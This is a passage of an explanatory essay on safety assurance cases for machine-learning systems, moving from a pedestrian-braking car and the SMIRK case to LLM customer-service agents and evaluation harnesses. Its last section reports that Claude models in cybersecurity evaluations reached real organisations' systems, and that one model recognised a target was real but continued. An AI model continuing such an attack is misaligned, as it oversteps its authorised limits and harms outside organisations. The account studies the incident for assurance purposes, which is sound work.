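What the team can do is look for single mistakes that would damage both legs. For the braking car, several are plausible:

- **The operational profile.** The component team weights its error rates by how often each condition occurs, and the system team draws its encounters from the same logs. If the logs contain too few encounters at dusk, both results are too optimistic.
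- **The labels.** The labelling guide might not count someone pushing a bicycle as a pedestrian. The detector's misses then don't appear in its error rate, and if the same guide supplies the simulator's list of pedestrians, no system trial includes such a person.
- **The simulator.** If both teams use images from the same program, pedestrians may stand out from the background too clearly in both.
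- **The hazard list.** A hazard that nobody listed is usually missing from both the component requirements and the test scenarios, as jaywalking may have been at Uber.

A modest doubt shared by both legs can outweigh their separate doubts. Suppose there is a 4% chance that the operational profile is wrong enough to undermine both legs, and that each leg has a 10% chance of being unsound once its separate doubts are included. The chance that both are unsound is then about 4.4%, of which 4 points come from the profile. Halving the separate doubts would hardly change that figure, but checking the profile against traffic counts from an independent source might. A second simulator, new labels from another team, or scenarios written by people who haven't seen the hazard list could similarly reduce doubt from other shared causes.

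Shared doubts limit CBI in the same way, because both θ and the n trials refer to failures under the assumed profile. If there is a 5% chance that the profile is seriously wrong, a result of 95% guarantees only about 90% confidence in the claim about actual use. More trials from the same profile cannot raise the guarantee above 95%.

### When the evidence disagrees

Suppose first that the car has passed its 8,300 trials, and the component analysis then finds that the detector misses pedestrians in dark clothing at dusk. These make up 1 in 1,000 encounters, and the model of the car predicts a collision in a tenth of them. This defect alone would produce 1 collision in 10,000 encounters, which is the entire permitted rate.

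The clean record is weak evidence against this, because the trials probably contained about eight such encounters, and a car with the defect would pass all 8,300 trials about 44% of the time. The team should therefore withdraw the prior of 0.9, which assumed that the detector had no such weakness, and run system trials in those conditions rather than average the good result with the bad one.

If 299 targeted trials all pass, the collision rate in these encounters is below 1% with 95% confidence, and the defect contributes less than 10⁻⁵ to the overall rate. That bound equals ε, so a team that wants to limit the defect's contribution to a tenth of ε needs 2,995 passing trials. Success would mean that some other part of the car compensates for the detector. The assurance case should name that part, because a later change to it could bring the danger back. If the targeted trials fail, the team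 has to repair the detector or exclude the conditions from the operating domain. After a repair, the 8,300 old trials count as evidence only to the extent that the team can show the new version is no worse.

The opposite conflict arises when the detector meets its target but the car still hits someone. The recordings from the trial should show whether the detector's output met its requirement.

If it was, the measurement of the detector is still valid, and the fault lies in the linking argument, the hazard analysis or another component. For instance, the label on a pedestrian may have kept changing when the requirement covered only missed detections. The team's small doubt about the linking argument has then become a known error, and the team must discard any θ that depended on it. The team needs to add the new pattern, derive a requirement from it and score the component recordings against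 that requirement, rather than tighten the permitted miss rate. The existing recordings may be enough for this.

If the detector did lose the pedestrian, the team needs to judge whether one such event is compatible with the component result. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, about 8% of campaigns of this size would contain at least one dangerous gap, so one event is surprising but possible. Two or more would occur in only about 0.3% of campaigns. Before attributing the event to chance, the team should check whether the trial involved conditions that were rare in the component data. In either case, it has to use the θ it recorded before the trials, because choosing θ afterwards would let it excuse almost any result.

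### Is numerical confidence false precision?

A critic could say that the arithmetic hides guesswork. Nobody can tell a θ of 0.9 from one of 0.8, yet the difference doubles the number of trials. A regulator who sees a figure such as 95% may also stop asking about the judgements behind it.

Some methods do not use numbers. *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles* (2024) holds that confidence in a conclusion follows from justified confidence in its premises and in the inference, so no separate argument about confidence is needed. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that numbers matter for showing that engineers have reduced risk as far as is reasonably practicable. He argues that they can be obtained in at least one meaningful case, but doubts that obtaining them is practical in every case.

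The critic is right about the precision, but leaving out the number does not remove the judgement. A regulator who accepts 8,300 trials without stating a θ has still decided that the other evidence is strong, and nobody can see how strong it had to be. Salako and Muhammad's reply is to repeat the calculation for the whole range of defensible values. If the decision stays the same, the exact θ doesn't matter. For the braking car, 17,300 clean trials support the claim for any θ of 0.8 or more. If the experts' answers range from 0.5 to 0.9, the team needs either 32,700 trials or better grounds for the prior.

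A stronger version of the objection is that the word "conservative" may overstate the result, which is a worst case only for the stated evidence, the assumed model of failure and the quantity in the claim. Zhao and colleagues show that the worst prior for confidence in a bound is not the worst for the expected failure rate, and that using one in place of the other gives optimistic answers. An assessor should therefore state the quantity and the assumptions alongside the percentage.

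Kläs and colleagues offer some protection against relying too heavily on the number. Their assurance case has two branches. In one, the team must meet a numerical target, and in the other, it must show that it has reduced the remaining risk as far as is reasonably practicable. A team that knows of a cheap repair for the dusk defect therefore has to make it, even if the calculated confidence is already above 95%.

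## Writing one assurance case and keeping it valid

The team behind the braking car now has a list of hazards, a risk budget, results for the detector and a record of whole-system trials. It still has to combine them into one argument that an outsider can check, and then keep that argument valid as the car changes.

### The argument from top to bottom

The assurance case sketched at the start covered only one hazard. A fuller version, again with invented figures, might read:

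- System claim: on dry city streets at up to 50 km/h, the braking function creates no unacceptable risk.
  - Hazard claim 1: the car hits the pedestrian in at most 2 encounters in 1,000.
    - Component claim: the detector loses a pedestrian within stopping range for 0.4 seconds or more in at most 1 encounter in 1,000. Evidence: detector tests on recorded encounters.
    - Interaction claim: without such a gap, the car hits the pedestrian in at most 1 encounter in 1,000. Evidence: whole-system tests in simulation and on a track.
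    - Linking argument: every encounter either contains a gap or does not, so the two rates together give at most 2 in 1,000.
  - Hazard claim 2: the car brakes hard for no reason at most once in 1,000 hours.
    - Component claim: phantom pedestrians that last long enough to trigger the brakes appear at most once in 2,000 hours. Evidence: detector outputs from recorded drives.
    - Interaction claim: all other causes, such as a tracker that misjudges someone's path on the pavement, add at most one event in 2,000 hours. Evidence: whole-system drives.
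    - Linking argument: the two rates add up.
  - Completeness claim: no other hazard matters much. Evidence: the hazard analysis, and system tests by people who have not seen the hazard list.

An unexpected cause of collisions, such as a label that keeps changing, does not invalidate the first linking argument, because a collision without a gap counts against the interaction claim. But the argument then depends heavily on the whole-system tests, which have to be varied enough to reveal such causes. A team that uses a finer breakdown, like the one in the Integration Safety Case for Perception, relies less on whole-system tests but has more steps to defend.

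The sum fails if the two teams define a gap differently. Suppose the component team counts only gaps of 0.5 seconds or more, while the system team excludes every run with a gap of 0.4 seconds or more. Neither claim then covers an encounter with a gap of 0.45 seconds, so both teams can report success even if the car hits people in those encounters.

Each side also relies on facts that only the other can establish, so it helps to list them:

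| Assumption | Who relies on it | Who has to support it |
|---|---|---|
| The braking logic drops a track after 0.4 seconds without a detection | Component team | System team |
| The car stops within 22 metres from 50 km/h | Component team | System team |
| The detector returns its boxes within 0.1 seconds | System team | Component team |
| The detector errs on simulated images as it does on real ones | System team | Component team |
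| A tenth of encounters happen at dusk | Both | Someone with independent traffic data |

A defeater is a stated reason why part of the argument may be wrong, and it belongs next to the part it threatens. For example, "The labelling guide leaves out people pushing bicycles" goes with the detector tests, and "All the recordings come from one dry summer" goes with the step from those tests to the component claim. A recorded collision without a gap goes with the interaction claim. The team can answer a defeater with evidence, narrow the claim until the defeater no longer applies, or record that it accepts the remaining doubt and why.

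### A public example

Companies rarely publish their assurance cases. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published a complete one for the learned component of SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system that runs only in the Pro-SiVIC simulator. They also released the code and 185 gigabytes of images, so readers can check the argument against its evidence.

SMIRK is based on the design of PeVi, the pedestrian warning system described earlier, but it also brakes. When the radar reports an object that the car would reach in less than 4 seconds, a detector called YOLOv5s searches the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, a monitor checks whether that part of the image resembles the training data. The monitor is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. It rebuilds images less accurately when they differ from the training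 data, so SMIRK rejects any image with a rebuilding error above 0.004. If the detection also passes some simple plausibility rules, such as that a pedestrian must be on the ground, the car brakes at full power.

The operating domain is deliberately limited to a single-lane country road between green fields, in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who moves in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h.

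The system requirement is that SMIRK brakes if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The "if" covers missed pedestrians, and the "only if" covers ghost braking, which means braking for something that is not a pedestrian. Participants in the hazard workshop rated both as potentially fatal. They judged a missed pedestrian easier to control, because the driver can still brake, whereas a driver can do almost nothing about ghost braking. This judgement matters later because, when the monitor rejects an image, SMIRK does not brake and relies on the driver to respond.

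The team refined the system requirement into limits on the component. It took the 93% detection target from a worked example in the guidance it followed and adapted other limits from earlier research. It says a feasibility study and system tests confirmed the 93% target. But it did not derive the limits from a permitted collision rate, so a reader cannot tell how often a car that meets all of them would hit someone.

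For data, the team simulated 616 walks for each of eight human figures, and 100 crossings by spheres, cubes, cones, pyramids and cylinders. The camera car stood still throughout. The team trained the detector on three of the figures and kept three others (a businesswoman, a child and a male construction worker) for the final verification, which engineers from another partner organisation carried out. The results on those 208,884 images were:

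| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | Detector with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images with a correct detection, within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians, within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image, within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | at most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The first row understates the detector's performance because the calculation includes images without a pedestrian. When there was a pedestrian within 80 metres, the detector alone found them 99.9% of the time. The largest position error was 12.8 cm, well within the 50 cm limit.

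### What the monitor cost

Borg and colleagues report that the component meets all its requirements. The detector alone produces too many false positives, and the monitor cuts them from 330 to 23 within 80 metres. But the monitor also rejects real pedestrians, which raises misses within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927.

For the last row of the table, the written requirement is that 99% of five-image sequences contain no more than one miss, so at most 1% may contain two or more. The test report uses a limit of 3% instead. SMIRK with its monitor has two or more misses in 2.3% of sequences, which meets the 3% limit but not the 1% limit. The misses also come in runs, since only about 0.4% of sequences would contain two or more if misses were scattered at random.

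Borg and colleagues name children as the most difficult group, but most of the missed children were more than 80 metres away, outside the required range. The misses added by the monitor were all within 50 metres, and most were of men (2,546, compared with 203 of children and 13 of women). The only man in the verification data is the construction worker. Each figure went through the same scenarios, so he should appear in about a third of the close images, which puts his miss rate at about 8%. That is above the 7% limit, although the average for all three figures is well below it.

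A likely reason is that his work clothes look different from the casual and business clothes in the training images. The monitor was designed to reject unfamiliar objects, and it did so here. Once the monitor rejects an object, SMIRK permanently treats it as an anomaly, so a single wrong rejection can stop the car from braking for that person at all. A reviewer should record this as a defeater against the requirement to recognise pedestrians whatever their appearance.

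The whole-system tests did not reveal the problem. The team chose 25 pedestrian scenarios out of 2,430 possible combinations, so that every pair of settings (such as a child and a fast car) occurred at least once. It added 13 scenarios with simple shapes, then repeated the tests with every numerical setting shifted at random by up to 10%. SMIRK never braked for a shape, and in the 25 original pedestrian scenarios it began braking at the first possible moment. The car still hit the pedestrian in two of them. In one, the pedestrian started 20 metres ahead and ran towards a car travelling at 16 m/s. In the other, the pedestrian started 15 metres ahead, and braking cut the impact speed from 11 to 3.1 m/s.

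Four of the 25 scenarios feature the construction worker, which makes eight runs including repeats. If SMIRK failed to brake for him in 8% of encounters, there would still be about a 50% chance that all eight runs would succeed. Even if the 50 pedestrian runs were a random sample of real encounters, they would show only that SMIRK fails to brake in less than about 6% of them. Four of the 25 scenarios also use a figure from the training data.

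The absence of ghost braking is even weaker evidence. These simulated scenes contain only what someone put there, and Borg and colleagues warn that this severely limits the variety of objects the detector can mistake for a person. They also gave all the shapes the same simplified radar signature, and say that more elaborate signatures might have changed the results.

The team claims only that the evidence for SMIRK's learned component is sufficient within the narrow domain and the simulator, and it says that nobody should ever use SMIRK in a real vehicle. The case leaves out deliberate attacks, people sitting or lying on the road, and other driver-assistance functions in the same car. The team removed most of the record of who contributed what because the industrial partners were very wary of liability, and it accepts that this weakens the work.

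### What the main guidance requires

SMIRK follows AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method that the University of York published in 2021. AMLAS divides the work into six stages: scoping, component requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. The stages produce 34 documents and other items of evidence, and standard argument patterns show where each belongs in the argument. York later published SACE (Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments), which covers the whole autonomous system.

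Three other documents come from standards bodies. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers dangers in road vehicles that arise without a malfunction, such as when a camera cannot cope with low sun. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. UL 4600, in its third edition of 2023, covers autonomous products that operate without human supervision, so it is not aimed at a driver aid like the braking function.

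| Guidance | Whole system | Learned component | Link between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMLAS | Takes the system's safety requirements as given, and requires integration tests | Requirements, data, training and independent verification | An argument that relates system hazards to component requirements |
| SACE | Operating context, hazardous scenarios, design, verification, and behaviour outside the intended context | Left mainly to AMLAS | Safety requirements passed down through each level of the design |
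| ISO 21448 | Known and unknown hazardous scenarios, including foreseeable misuse | Limitations of sensors and algorithms, as causes of hazards | Conditions that turn a limitation into dangerous behaviour |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Takes vehicle-level safety requirements as its starting point | AI safety requirements, data, testing and monitoring after release | Derivation of the AI requirements from the vehicle's |
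| UL 4600 | A safety case for the complete product and its whole life | One subject within that safety case | Indicators, measured in service, that show whether claims still hold |

Borg and colleagues used AMLAS together with ISO 21448, then a draft, and found that the two fit well. The ISO process kept attention on the whole system, and AMLAS specified what evidence to collect about the component. Borg and colleagues also note that such standards leave each organisation to decide how to collect evidence and why it is enough. None of the five documents sets how many missed pedestrians are acceptable for a given car. A team can therefore follow every stage of the guidance and still, like the SMIRK team, have component limits that it has not traced to a collision rate. AMLAS makes this easy because its argument starts from the assumption that someone has already allocated the system's safety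 requirements correctly.

### The UN regulation on automated driving

On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving systems. It adopted them as both a global technical regulation and a UN Regulation, which GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists as number 185. The rules do not cover assistance systems, so they would not apply to SMIRK or the braking car.

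At the forum's March session, Japan's representative explained that the draft rules rely more on safety management, a safety case and in-service monitoring than on fixed pass-or-fail tests, according to a report on GlobalAutoRegs. A manufacturer must show, through simulation, track tests and road trials, that its system poses no unreasonable risk and performs at least as well as a competent human driver. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) adds that vehicles must record safety-relevant data and that virtual test tools must meet credibility criteria.

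A June proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) would also require manufacturers to document what each simulation toolchain covers and its limits. Because simulators often give conflicting results, a reviewer could use this record to identify which interaction claims need physical tests.

The same rules have different legal effects in different countries. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* explains that under a 1958 agreement with 62 parties, a vehicle made in one member country can go on sale in the others without further checks. The United States, Canada and China belong instead to a 1998 agreement, which does not provide for mutual recognition. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that China is preparing mandatory national standards with more detailed technical requirements.

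News reports differ on when the rules take effect. An official told AFP he expected January 2027, while WAM reported roughly one month after adoption. January is more plausible for the 1958 agreement, under which a new regulation usually takes about six months to enter into force. The rules' effect will depend largely on how authorities interpret a standard like "no unreasonable risk". GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) describes draft guidance on this, which was due before a UN working party in September 2026.

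### What survives a change

An assurance case describes one version of a system in one set of conditions. Kapusta and colleagues therefore make upkeep one of the three phases of their process, after preparing for assurance and establishing it. They require a written assurance plan, and they make any declaration of assurance conditional on the work that maintains it. The plan for the braking car could include a table like this:

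| Change | Evidence that survives | Work to redo |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining the detector | Hazard list, linking argument, brake tests, simulations that used a perfect detector | Component tests on fresh data, monitor tests, and whole-system tests with the real detector |
| Changing the braking logic | The detector's recorded outputs and their labels | Dangerous gap length, error injection, risk budget, whole-system tests |
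| Adding dusk to the operating domain | Daylight results, for daylight only | Hazard analysis, operational profile, then component, monitor and system tests at dusk |
| An incident | Recordings, and measurements that the incident does not contradict | The claim that proved false and every claim that depends on it |

A team needs more than better average performance from a retrained detector to justify reusing old whole-system trials. Suppose the SMIRK team retrained the detector on more pictures of the construction worker to fix the problem with him. Little would change, because the detector already recognised him and the monitor rejected him. The team would have to retrain the monitor, which might then accept more cones and spheres, so the team would also have to repeat the tests for ghost braking.

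A change to conventional code can invalidate a claim about a component, as with the tracker in the stopped-car study. If the braking logic starts to drop tracks after 0.3 seconds instead of 0.4, a team that stored the detector's output for every image can count the gaps again, but a team that kept only the summary "at most 1 encounter in 1,000" has to rerun the tests.

Extending the operating domain takes a lot of work, partly because it also changes the link between component and system behavior. Adding dusk, for example, introduces new detector errors, but also headlights, drivers who see less, and perhaps more people walking home. The daylight results remain valid, but daylight now makes up a smaller share of use, so the team has to divide the risk budget again.

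Evidence can also go out of date while the product stays the same, because the world changes. In the stop-sign example by Kläs and colleagues, the chance that the car meets something outside its tested domain rises over time as sign designs change and vehicles travel farther. They estimate this chance from fleet data and how often sign designs have changed. The permitted total was 0.2%, so if tests show that the model misses at most 0.1% of signs within the domain, the chance of being outside it can rise to about 0.1% before the argument fails. If that chance starts at 0.05% and rises by an invented 0.01 percentage points a year, the case expires after about five years, and the team can write that date into the plan.

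### Reusable arguments

Several research groups offer templates because many products need the same kinds of claim. A template gives the structure of an argument, and the team fills in its own hazards, limits and results. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) classifies claims, arguments and evidence, then combines them into templates and four patterns for recurring problems. One pattern covers updates and redeployment.

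They also describe three supporting tools. A builder would update the case after each round of design or testing, a validator would let regulators check that it is complete, and a registry would store approved versions so that auditors can trace changes. This would address a weakness of assurance cases kept on paper, where a test result can stop applying to the current version without anyone noticing.

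Evidence that templates work in practice is still limited. Lee and colleagues apply theirs to a government system that evaluates tenders, and SMIRK, which applies AMLAS, is a more thorough trial. The SMIRK team believes it was the first to apply the whole method independently of its inventors, although the inventors gave the team a workshop. Both examples show that people can fill in the templates. Researchers could test whether templates also help reviewers catch mistakes by planting known errors in two versions of the same case, one with a template and one without, and comparing how many the reviewers find. The SMIRK case would suit this experiment well because the 3% limit and the construction worker are problems it already contains.

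### Reading the monitors together

Once the car is in use, a component monitor reports whether the detector's output looks doubtful, and a system monitor reports whether the car is still safe. Neither report alone is enough to decide what the car should do. If the car reacted to every doubtful image, it would brake or warn so often that drivers would soon switch the function off, but if it reacted only to a shrinking distance, it might react too late.

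A useful system measure for the braking car is the time to collision with whatever the radar reports ahead. At 50 km/h, the car needs about 22 metres to stop, including the 0.4-second delay, so it has to react at least 1.6 seconds before it would reach a stationary pedestrian. The combined rules might be:

| Detector output | Radar | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Path clear | None |
| Doubtful | Path clear | Record it and carry on |
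| Doubtful | Object in the path, little time left | Fallback |
| Normal, with no pedestrian reported | Object in the path, little time left | Fallback, then a review of the assurance case |

Suppose the detector mistakes a poster at a bus stop for a pedestrian. The monitor flags the image as unfamiliar, but the radar detects nothing in the car's path, so the error does no harm. The same kind of alarm needs a different response when the radar detects an object 25 metres ahead in the lane. In the SMIRK results, some errors were also harmless. Distant children often counted as false positives because the box around them was slightly the wrong size, although braking for them would have been correct.

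The choice of fallback involves another trade-off. SMIRK leaves the driver to deal with a rejected object, which is a poor choice if the driver has come to rely on the system. Braking on the radar signal alone would protect the construction worker, but the car would also brake for cones, which is the hazard the monitor was meant to prevent. A loud warning followed by gentle braking might be a reasonable compromise, provided the team tests it as part of the whole system.

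The last row of the table matters most for the assurance case. If the detector reports nothing, its monitor raises no alarm, and the car is still about to hit something, then either the monitor has a blind spot or the argument omits a cause. The team should treat this as a new defeater even if the driver brakes in time, because a fallback that keeps working can otherwise hide a false claim for years.

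The team should still count harmless errors, because a rising number may be the first sign that conditions have changed. Suppose the fleet has 50,000 encounters a month and the component claim permits one dangerous gap in 1,000. The team should then expect at most 50 gaps a month on average. Chance alone would produce 70 or more in fewer than 1 month in 100, so 70 is a sensible point at which to reopen the component claim. The log shows a gap when the detector loses a pedestrian and finds them again, but not when it never sees the pedestrian, because there is no track to interrupt. The team needs radar records and collision reports to find those cases.

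Operational records are now growing quickly. The Korea Herald's report cites an estimate that robotaxi fleets in China and the United States reached 8,000 vehicles in 2025. If each drove 100 miles a day, together they would cover the 275 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's calculation in about 11 months. But those miles would be split among several companies and many software versions, so they could not all count as evidence in a single assurance case.

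Records are also of little use if people rarely review them, as at Uber before the Tempe crash. An assurance plan should therefore name the person who reads the monitor logs, state how often they read them, and list which findings require which claims to be reopened.

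## Systems built on general-purpose models

The detector in the braking car does one job, and its engineers can list the ways it might do it badly. Many newer products instead rely on a large language model, a network that has learned from a vast amount of text and produces text one small piece at a time. One company, the developer, trains the model and sells access to it. Another, the deployer, builds a product around it.

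An online shop, for example, might use such a model for customer service. Conventional software finds the relevant shop policies and passes them to the model with the customer's message. The model can then reply, or it can call a tool to look up an order, issue a refund or pass the conversation to staff. Engineers call this kind of system an agent because it can take actions as well as answer messages.

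### What changes with a language model

Nobody writes a complete specification of what a language model should do. As Lee and colleagues point out, developers train it on a simple objective, such as predicting the next piece of text, and discover its capabilities afterwards. There may also be no agreed right answer to test against. Teams then often argue by comparison, for instance that the agent is no worse than the staff it replaces. If the shop never measured how often its staff got refunds wrong, it has no error rate to compare with the agent's.

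The inputs are open-ended too, because customers can write anything, and a few will try to manipulate the agent. Attackers can keep trying, and they change their methods when a defence works, whereas the operational profile of pedestrians doesn't change when the detector improves. Suppose the shop runs 2,995 attempted manipulations without a failure, which supports a failure rate below 0.1%. At a rate of 0.1%, someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding. An average failure rate is therefore a poor measure of security, although it is useful for ordinary customers.

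Tools put the model in a closed loop, where the result of each call affects its next step, even if it looked up the wrong order. If a task takes eight tool calls, each correct 99% of the time, and errors are independent, all eight will be correct only 92% of the time. A real agent may notice a mistake and recover, or one mistake may lead to another, so the shop has to measure performance on complete tasks.

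Finally, the supplier may change the model. Lee and colleagues note that this can happen outside the system owner's control, sometimes without notice. The shop then can't freeze the version it tested.

### Which earlier steps still work

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, place AI-enabled systems on a scale by how much of the system is AI. Cars, which have a lot of conventional engineering around the learned parts, are near one end, and products that are little more than a general-purpose model and a prompt are at the other. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that a specific purpose lets engineers identify the possible harms and work out how dependable the system has to be.

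The shop's agent has a specific purpose even though its model doesn't. Its hazards include paying refunds that nobody is owed, refusing ones that customers are owed, revealing someone's address, and telling a customer that a refund has gone through when it hasn't. Most of the earlier methods therefore have something to work on, but several lack an input:

| Method | Use for the shop's agent | What is missing |
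|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | Works much as it does for the car | A full list of what the model could do if misused |
| Error-free samples | Work for ordinary conversations with a clear pass or fail | An operational profile before launch, and a reliable grader |
| Robustness proofs | Little use | A mathematical description of all the ways to reword a message without changing its meaning |
| Markov chains | Work for a fixed sequence of steps | A small set of states that describes a free conversation |
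| Contracts between components | Work for the conventional code | A guarantee from the model |
| Conservative Bayesian inference | The formula still holds | Evidence for the prior, and a model that stays the same |

Whole-system tests don't need such input, but their results apply only to the configuration the team tested, which is a serious restriction for language models.

### One model, two harnesses

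A harness is the software that passes information to a model, manages its memory and carries out its actions. Even a test of "the model alone" needs one. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* shows how much the choice of harness can matter. ARC Prize's ARC-AGI-3 benchmark is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, scored on how efficiently the player solves them compared with people. In September 2026, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on it with two harnesses.

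With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter uses the context management OpenAI designed for its models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations instead of losing parts of them.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
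| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings. At maximum effort, changing the harness added about 36 percentage points. Raising reasoning effort from none to the maximum added 27.5 points with the Standard harness but only 1.9 with the Provider Adapter. Because the effects of the model and the software depend on each other, the score can't be divided into a fixed share for each.

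OpenAI had reported a similar effect in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the history raised the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. OpenAI has a commercial interest in that result, but ARC Prize's own measurements of the later model show an effect in the same direction.

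The Standard harness compares models from different companies on equal terms, while the adapter shows what a model can do with software designed for it. Both are sensible tests, but comparing a score from one with a score from the other is misleading. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the first figure came from the adapter and the second from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness.

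The right harness depends on the claim. If the shop claims that its agent is reliable, it should test the agent with its own harness. A developer who claims that a model is safe because it can't do something dangerous should test with the strongest harness anyone is likely to build, since a weak one makes the model look less capable than it is.

### A customer-service agent at both levels

*How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), a guide from Singapore's AI Safety Institute (AISI), uses customer service to explain why the model and system levels differ. A model tested alone might invent a historical fact. With the same weakness, a chatbot could invent a refund policy, and an agent might pay the wrong refund or claim to have taken an action it didn't take.

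No published study seems to follow one customer-service agent from model evaluation through to whole-system tests, so the figures for the shop here are invented. Many of the tests come from the guide.

The shop starts with model evaluations, comparing several models on how well they follow instructions, answer from a supplied document and resist manipulation. Singapore AISI warns that a high rank on a public leaderboard doesn't show that a model is fit for a particular product. As with the steering networks, a bad score is more informative than a good one. Suppose the chosen model answers 2% of policy questions wrongly when it has the right document.

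**Retrieval.** The software finds the right document for 95% of questions. When it supplies the wrong one, the model gives a wrong answer 60% of the time and otherwise admits that it doesn't know. The overall rate of wrong answers is

$$0.95 \times 0.02 + 0.05 \times 0.6 = 0.049$$

or 4.9%, more than twice what the model evaluation suggested. A better model that halves the 2% would only bring the total down to about 4%. Improving retrieval from 95% to 99% would bring it down to 2.6% with the same model.

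**Permissions.** The model can request a refund, but conventional code should decide whether to pay it. The code can check that the order belongs to the logged-in customer, that the money goes back to the original card and that the amount is no more than £50. The team can then replace the model with a program that makes the most damaging requests the interface allows. This reverses the first step of staged integration, which uses a perfect component. With 2,000 eligible orders a day, the maximum loss is £100,000 a day. A daily limit of £5,000 on all refunds reduces the maximum to £5,000, however badly the model behaves.

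This guarantee is strong because it needs no assumption about the model, but it covers only harms that simple code can detect. The code can't check whether a vase arrived broken, and a refund limit doesn't help a customer whose valid claim the agent refuses.

If an agent has to follow a fixed procedure, Singapore AISI suggests checking whether it makes the right tool calls in the right order. If the agent can choose its own route, it makes more sense to check the result, such as whether a refund record is correct and matches what the agent told the customer. The test environment also has to reproduce the tools faithfully, including their failures.

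Suppose the payment service sends a refund, but its confirmation arrives too late. The agent treats the call as failed and tries again, so the customer gets two refunds. The payment service has paid as requested, and retrying a failed call is reasonable. Tests with tools that always respond promptly would miss the problem. The shop can fix it without changing the model by giving each refund a unique reference, so that the payment service ignores a repeat.

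A filter that blocks any reply containing an address will also block a refund confirmation that correctly includes the customer's own address. The customer, seeing no reply, may then ask for the refund again. A filter that reads only replies also can't stop the agent from emailing private data through a tool. Singapore AISI recommends testing individual components after a failure so that the team can learn whether data leaked through a tool or in a reply and repair the right safeguard.

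The guide doesn't discuss the handover to staff, where interaction risks may be hardest to see. Suppose the agent handles 10,000 conversations a day and passes 5% of them to staff, who have 50 working hours between them. That leaves 6 minutes for each case. If a stricter filter raises the share to 15%, they have 2 minutes. The filter would do better in its own tests, but staff would have less time to catch what it missed. Staff may also come to trust the agent's summaries, much as the operator in Tempe came to trust the car. To check this, the shop could plant known errors in some summaries over several weeks and count how many the staff correct.

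Someone also has to grade thousands of conversations. Teams often use another language model as the judge, which Singapore AISI says can be inconsistent and may have the same biases as the system under test. If the judge detects 80% of failures, 2,995 passes support a failure rate below 0.125% instead of 0.1%. This small correction assumes that the judge misses failures more or less at random, but a judge built on the same model as the agent may consistently miss the mistakes the agent is most likely to make.

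The guide suggests setting pass marks by comparing the agent with earlier versions, similar systems or people, and by naming some failures that are unacceptable however rarely they occur. If one of these failures appears in testing, the team has to fix it and test again. As with a retrained detector, the second test should use new conversations as well as the one that failed.

Tests before release will not find every failure. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed new kinds of failure that existing evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new evaluations and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before it restored limited use. The shop could similarly start by letting the agent draft replies and refunds that staff must approve.

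### When the test environment is part of the failure

An evaluation of an agent is itself a system, with a model, tools, a network and people who run it. In July 2026, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its cybersecurity evaluation runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes six runs in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems belonging to three organisations.

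The models' task was to break into simulated networks so that Anthropic could measure their abilities. According to the prompt, they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside partner that provided the test environment meant that they did have access. When the models found real systems, they mostly treated them as part of the exercise.

The evaluation depended on isolation in two ways. The instruction to attack was harmless only if every reachable target was simulated. Anthropic had also left out the misuse filters and monitoring that accompany its released models, to measure what the models could do without them, and this was reasonable only if the environment was sealed. Because the environment was not sealed, the models could attack real targets without those safeguards in place. Anthropic believes that its usual safeguards would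 have blocked the behaviour.

The models' behaviour also mattered. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that it had reached a real system, but continued. Claude Mythos 5 considered that it might be on the real internet, but wrongly concluded that it was still in a simulation. An internal research model stopped once it worked out that its target was real, although Anthropic would have liked it to stop earlier. Anthropic sees a possible improvement in newer models, but warns that three separate incidents are not a controlled comparison.

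Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (getting a model to act as its developers intend). This seems fair as an account of how the models reached the internet, but it is less convincing for the runs in which Opus 4.7 knew the system was real and carried on. As with the detector and the tracker, either a closed network or a model that stopped would have prevented the harm. Anthropic plans to work on both.

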